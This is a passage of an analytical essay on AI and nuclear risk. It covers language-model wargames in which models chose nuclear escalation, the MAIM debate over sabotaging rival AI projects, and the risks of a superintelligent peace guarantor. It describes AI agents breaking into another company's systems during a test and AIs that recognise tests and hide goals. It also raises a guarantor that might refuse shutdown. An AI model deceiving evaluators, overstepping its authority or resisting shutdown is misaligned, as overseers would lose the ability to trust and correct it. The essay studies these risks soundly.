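Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate version in which two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened. Three models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

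| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic attack, or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The opponent lowered its level of force only 25% of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

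GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested the model only in games without deadlines would have thought it much safer than it was. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in.

These results are weak evidence of how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons. The games rewarded winning, and a model loses nothing in a nuclear war. Payne also gave the imaginary leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression came from the instructions.

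Jensen and colleagues used a different design and found much less nuclear use than Payne did. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of several options. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, but a 1.9% chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 26% of games, so the length of the games explains only part of the difference.

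The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Even the language of a prompt can change a model's advice on nuclear strikes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five other models launched in nearly every case, whatever the language. These rates are not forecasts, because the game made launching the best move and never mentioned civilians. But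 a tool whose advice changes this much with the wording is a poor adviser for a crisis.

Inconsistent answers would also help officials who had already decided what advice they wanted. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 10% of runs, an official who asked it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. A president who saw only that answer would not know about the other runs.

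### Whether the gains outweigh the dangers

AI will probably make false alarms rarer in quiet times and make crises more dangerous. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25%, of which 0.05% comes from false alarms. If AI halved the risk from false alarms, it would cut the total by 0.025 percentage points, but a rise of one eighth in the risk from other causes would cancel that gain. Leaders' fear of losing their missiles could easily cause a rise that large, so on present evidence AI seems slightly more likely to raise the total risk than to lower it. The danger is greatest for countries such as China, whose second strike is less secure than that of the United States.

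Governments could keep much of the benefit of AI in warning systems by letting it dismiss alarms but never confirm them. If the software dismissed a real attack, the country might lose its silos, but its submarines could still retaliate. Only a state that trusted its submarines to survive would accept this rule, so limits on tracking submarines might make warning safer by as much as better software would. Such limits would be hard to check. Limiting the tracking of mobile missiles would be even harder, because the satellites that count a rival's launchers for a treaty can also help to target them.

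To test how well the software handles false alarms, a warning centre could run it alongside the existing system for some years without letting officers act on its output. Serious false alarms are so rare that ten years might bring only nine. If the software correctly dismissed all nine, we could be 95% confident only that it dismisses more than 72% of such alarms. The lesser alarms, of which NORAD once had more than 140 a year, would provide much better evidence of how it performs on ordinary days.

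The military could measure whether crews trust AI too much by putting experienced crews through simulated crises, some with the AI and some without, and including false alarms that the AI wrongly identified as attacks. If the crews with AI caught fewer of these false alarms, the military would know that keeping a person in the loop was not enough to guard against the AI's errors.

The effect on second-strike forces is harder to test in public, because a navy that used AI to hunt its own submarines would keep the results secret. Outsiders could instead watch whether China keeps its missiles off launch on warning as American tracking improves. If it did, the danger would look smaller than Chinese researchers fear.

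## Whether a superintelligent guarantor could be reached and trusted

Better inspection and warning would still leave the great powers free to fight each other. A superintelligent guarantor could stop them, but the race to build one might cause a nuclear war. If the builders succeeded, the guarantor might follow its own goals, or it might obey the builders perfectly and keep them in power permanently.

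### Whether the race would start a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country close to building a superintelligence would alarm its rivals whatever its plans were. If the country lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could probably dominate everyone else. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the cold war.

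The rivals would start by spying. They could then secretly spoil the AI's training, for instance by getting an insider to corrupt the data or by making its chips fail more often. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the developers might blame the poor results on bad luck. If secret sabotage failed, the rivals could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A buried data centre would be protected from missiles, but it would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

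Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that does AI research without people. If ten thousand copies of a system as good as a top researcher, each working a hundred times as fast, sped up the field only tenfold, they might still achieve a decade of progress in a year. A lead of a few months could then become permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say in advance what they would sabotage and how far they would go, to put data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them.

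MAIM would tend to block a guarantor that one country built alone, but it might make a negotiated one more likely, because states that can sabotage each other's projects have something to bargain with.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect a race to make an attack more likely. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage even over a country with nuclear weapons, as people who want it to build superintelligence first say, then China has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. They see only three ways for Washington to avoid this danger, and each has a problem. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres and power use would be hard to conceal. China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither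 side could spare time for safety.

Suppose Beijing thinks an American project has a 50% chance of leaving China at Washington's mercy. Bombing the data centres would cut that to 10% but carry a 20% risk of nuclear war. If Beijing considers the two outcomes equally bad, attacking lowers its chance of disaster from 50% to 28%. If Beijing thinks the project has only a 5% chance of succeeding, attacking would be reckless. The danger of preventive war therefore depends heavily on how likely governments think a superintelligence project is to succeed.

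*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival over AI. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and many officials are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Sabotage might not work. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government would probably worry much more if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

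### Whether sabotage would keep the peace

MAIM's critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the standoff as stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that it is unclear which kinds of AI development should provoke an attack and whether sabotage could stop them.

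Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test them. Critics also worry that AI research could run out of control within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

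Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. Wildeford and Delaney are also sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they doubt that governments have the foresight to respond aggressively, or that one country could gain a decisive lead when China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects and prepare attacks on them anyway, because that is their job.

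Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raise the more damaging objection that a threat of sabotage gives a country little reason to stop its AI project. A country that ignores the threat and is sabotaged loses little more than it would by giving up the project itself. Nuclear deterrence is different because an attacker would lose its cities. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow a determined rival and push it towards safer methods. They may be right, but governments might then often have to carry out their threats.

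Each attack could then escalate. If rivals sabotaged one project every five years, and one attack in fifty led to nuclear war, sabotage would add 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk, more than the nuclear experts' entire estimate of 0.25%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from the race itself and that MAIM makes them more manageable. If the dangers do come from the race, they are a reason not to race at all.

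Katzke and Futerman think that states could hold back instead. They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the other. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival will hold back with probability r, a state can expect 10r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r) from racing. Holding back is better whenever r is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspectors would need to provide only modest reassurance.

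The result depends on setting the value of winning a race at 2, which assumes that the winner gains very little. If a government valued winning at 9, it would hold back only if it were at least 50% sure that its rival would too. If it valued winning at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. A government that expected to end up with a loyal and reliable guarantor might well value winning that highly.

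Preventive war is mainly a danger if one country builds the guarantor alone. Rivals would have less reason to attack a joint project, though each would worry that the other was running a second project in secret.

### Whether the guarantor would keep to its rules

A joint project could still produce an AI that does something none of its builders intended, which is known as the alignment problem. Developers often train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but Rendall and colleagues point out that many goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI that enforces a treaty because it values peace might look the same in training as one that enforces it while waiting for more power.

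In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

We can't infer from either incident what a superintelligence would do, and a developer ought to shelve an unreliable model. But rival governments would have good reason to want more than a developer's assurances before relying on its AI for their survival.

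How much testing they would want depends on the risk they would accept. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the first atomic bomb project, would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that testing the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists calculated that the risk was lower. Nobody can calculate a guarantor's chance of failure in this way, so its builders would have to rely heavily on tests. Showing with 95% confidence that it met Compton's limit would take about a million independent tests without a failure.

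Even a million successful tests would prove little if the AI could recognise them as tests. According to Rendall and colleagues, the most advanced current systems often can, and they sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the guarantor has hidden goals and can recognise every test, and that otherwise it is obedient. It would pass every test in either case, so the chance of hidden goals would still be 10% afterwards.

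Moscow and Beijing would therefore need evidence that a deceptive AI could not fake. Above all, they would need to understand why the AI acts as it does. Rendall and colleagues describe this as largely unknown for today's systems. Moscow and Beijing would also have to confirm that the AI in charge of the weapons was the one their engineers had examined, and that nobody had given it secret instructions. Joint training and shared custody would help prevent one country from cheating the others, but would do little about an AI that deceived all its builders.

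Supporters can reply that the risk depends on how people build the guarantor. Builders with decades to work could study weaker systems first and abandon designs that failed. Rendall and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That suggests serious concern, but it doesn't measure the risk from a carefully built guarantor.

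A race would make careful work much harder. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It would build the AI, even though this means accepting a 10% risk of human extinction to avoid a 20% risk of its own defeat or worse. If three countries each independently took a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27%.

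### Whether it would keep its builders in power

Perfect obedience would bring a different danger, because whoever gave the AI its orders could abuse its power. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies could also defeat any opposition at home, so the few people who controlled it, whether company executives or security officials, could more easily carry out a coup. In a race, they would also have built it quickly and in secret, without public debate about its powers. Citizens might then be able to hope for "enlightened despotism" at best.

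Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence, partly because a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could create dictators in America too.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war between them, to a single power that absorbed the rest. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy.

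That prediction at least meant that a world tyranny could not last. A guarantor could make one last, since it could watch remote provinces as closely as the capital. If an AI could enforce a peace treaty for 500 years, it could probably enforce a dictator's wishes for just as long.

Katzke and Futerman compare the guarantor to soldiers, who should refuse illegal orders. Its builders could give it a constitution that overrides its operators' instructions. But an AI that can refuse a tyrant's orders might also refuse an order to shut down, so this protection against bad rulers would make a faulty guarantor harder to correct.

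Sharing control among many states might help with both problems. One design would put most of the world's advanced AI computing under an international body, modelled at first on the European Coal and Steel Community. About 30% of the member states could together switch the machines off, so a few powerful members could not protect a dangerous project. The body would also put its data centres far from cities, so that a state could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people.

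Applying this design to a guarantor involves a difficult trade-off. Suppose ten states each hold a key that can help switch it off. In a crisis, each state has a 5% chance of turning its key if the guarantor is working properly, and a 50% chance if it has gone wrong. The table shows the results if the states decide independently.

| Keys needed to switch it off | Chance of stopping a good guarantor | Chance of stopping a bad one |
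| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 38% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

Requiring three states to agree before the guarantor can be switched off is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because allies do not decide independently. A great power with two loyal allies could switch it off the night before an invasion. A state that could bomb the guarantor's data centres could also disable it before invading.

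Shared control might still be useful, because everyone would notice if three states switched the guarantor off, and the rest could prepare to defend themselves. But the guarantor would then be more a reliable warning of danger than a guarantee of peace. A superintelligence that had gone wrong might also find a way to disable the keys.

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) propose to begin by changing how states behave. They fear both a state that uses a superintelligence to conquer the world and a superintelligence that does so for itself. They think the danger comes from building a superintelligence while people still regard war as normal. Their treaty would help end existing wars and prevent new ones, and a separate convention would cover AI and cyberweapons. They hope the treaty might even influence a superintelligence, particularly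 one that valued peace.

That last hope is very speculative, and the treaty would have the same commitment problem as any other. But agreeing on the treaty first would make a guarantor less dangerous, because it could enforce rules that states had already accepted, and its builders would have less freedom to write their own. If the treaty worked well for long enough, states would also have less need for a guarantor.

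### How long a guarantor would take to repay its risk

Let q be the one-time risk from building a guarantor, and p the yearly risk that it would remove if it worked. Without the guarantor, the cumulative risk over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T. Setting this equal to q gives the break-even time:

T = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

The guarantor removes more risk than it adds if the danger would otherwise last longer than T years. The table uses three values of q: the 10% from Katzke and Futerman's example, 1%, and Compton's three in a million. None is an estimate of the real risk. The last column uses Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war, which comes to about 1 in 100,000 a year.

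| One-time risk, q | Nuclear catastrophe at 0.25% a year | Nuclear catastrophe at 0.05% a year | Existential catastrophe at 0.001% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 42 years | 211 years | About 10,500 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 20 years | About 1,000 years |
| 0.0003% | 11 hours | 2 days | 4 months |

Accepting the guarantor means taking a one-time 10% risk of human extinction or of losing control of the future for good. In return, it would remove a 0.25% annual risk of nuclear catastrophe, but on Ord's figures humanity could recover from nearly all such catastrophes. If we count only existential risk, the guarantor would take about 10,500 years to prevent as much risk as it introduced. That falls to 42 years if we treat every nuclear catastrophe as equal to extinction or permanent loss of control.

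Counting expected deaths is a compromise between the two. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The nuclear experts' forecasts imply almost 900,000 expected deaths a year from nuclear war, so the guarantor would need about 900 years to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. On the superforecasters' figures, it would need about 2,000 years. This count leaves out everyone who would have been born later, so it makes extinction look less bad than many people think it is.

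The danger that the race starts a nuclear war is easier to weigh, because the guarantor would prevent the same kind of harm. If the race had a 5% chance of starting one, a working guarantor would offset that risk in about 20 years by removing an annual risk of 0.25%, or in about 100 years by removing one of 0.05%. For someone who cares about the next 500 years, the risk of war during the race is therefore a much weaker objection than an equal risk of losing control. Permanent tyranny should be weighed like loss of control if it would destroy most of what humanity could become.

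These times assume that the yearly risk stays constant. If the existential risk from nuclear war starts at 1 in 100,000 per year and halves every 50 years, the total will never exceed about 0.07%. A guarantor with a 10% or even a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe would then add more risk than it removed, however long it kept the peace.

The guarantor looks better if it would also protect people from other existential dangers, such as engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence built by someone else. If these dangers together posed a risk of 0.1% a year, a guarantor with a 10% risk of its own would take about 105 years to remove as much risk as it added. Most of its value would then come from preventing dangers other than nuclear war.

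### Waiting and never building

A country that turns down a guarantor with a 10% risk today could still accept a safer one later. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year of research lowers the guarantor's risk by more than the risk of going that year without one.

Suppose a delay would cut q from 10% to 1%. If the risk of nuclear catastrophe is 0.25% a year, it would be worth waiting up to 38 years, even if we treated such a catastrophe as if it were as bad as extinction. If we count only existential risks, it would be worth waiting about 9,500 years. But once q had fallen to 0.1%, more research could lower it by at most another 0.1 percentage points, which would justify waiting only another five months by the first measure and 100 years by the second.

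Never building a guarantor is the safest choice only if q would always stay above the total risk that the guarantor could remove. On Ord's figures, that total is about 0.5% over 500 years. For someone who cares only about existential risk over that period, a guarantor would be worth building only once q fell below 0.5%, and even then waiting longer might make it safer still. Rendall and colleagues can therefore consistently oppose a race even though they think nuclear deterrence is statistically almost certain to fail eventually.

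Many proposals for restraint would delay superintelligence. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* presents a treaty that would halt AI development short of superintelligence, partly because people may need a long time to learn how to align such systems. It warns that some plans for racing would leave only a couple of months for this work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the standoff they describe is not meant to last for decades.

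Waiting may also become harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds every year, a project that needs a million today would need only about 4,000 in five years. Inspectors can easily find a data centre with a million chips, but 4,000 would be much easier to hide.

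A permanent ban would have to outlast all of these improvements. If the chance of someone successfully breaking it were 0.25% a year, the chance over 500 years would be 71%. The world would then face a superintelligence anyway, probably one built in secret and without the checks that a joint project could have agreed on.
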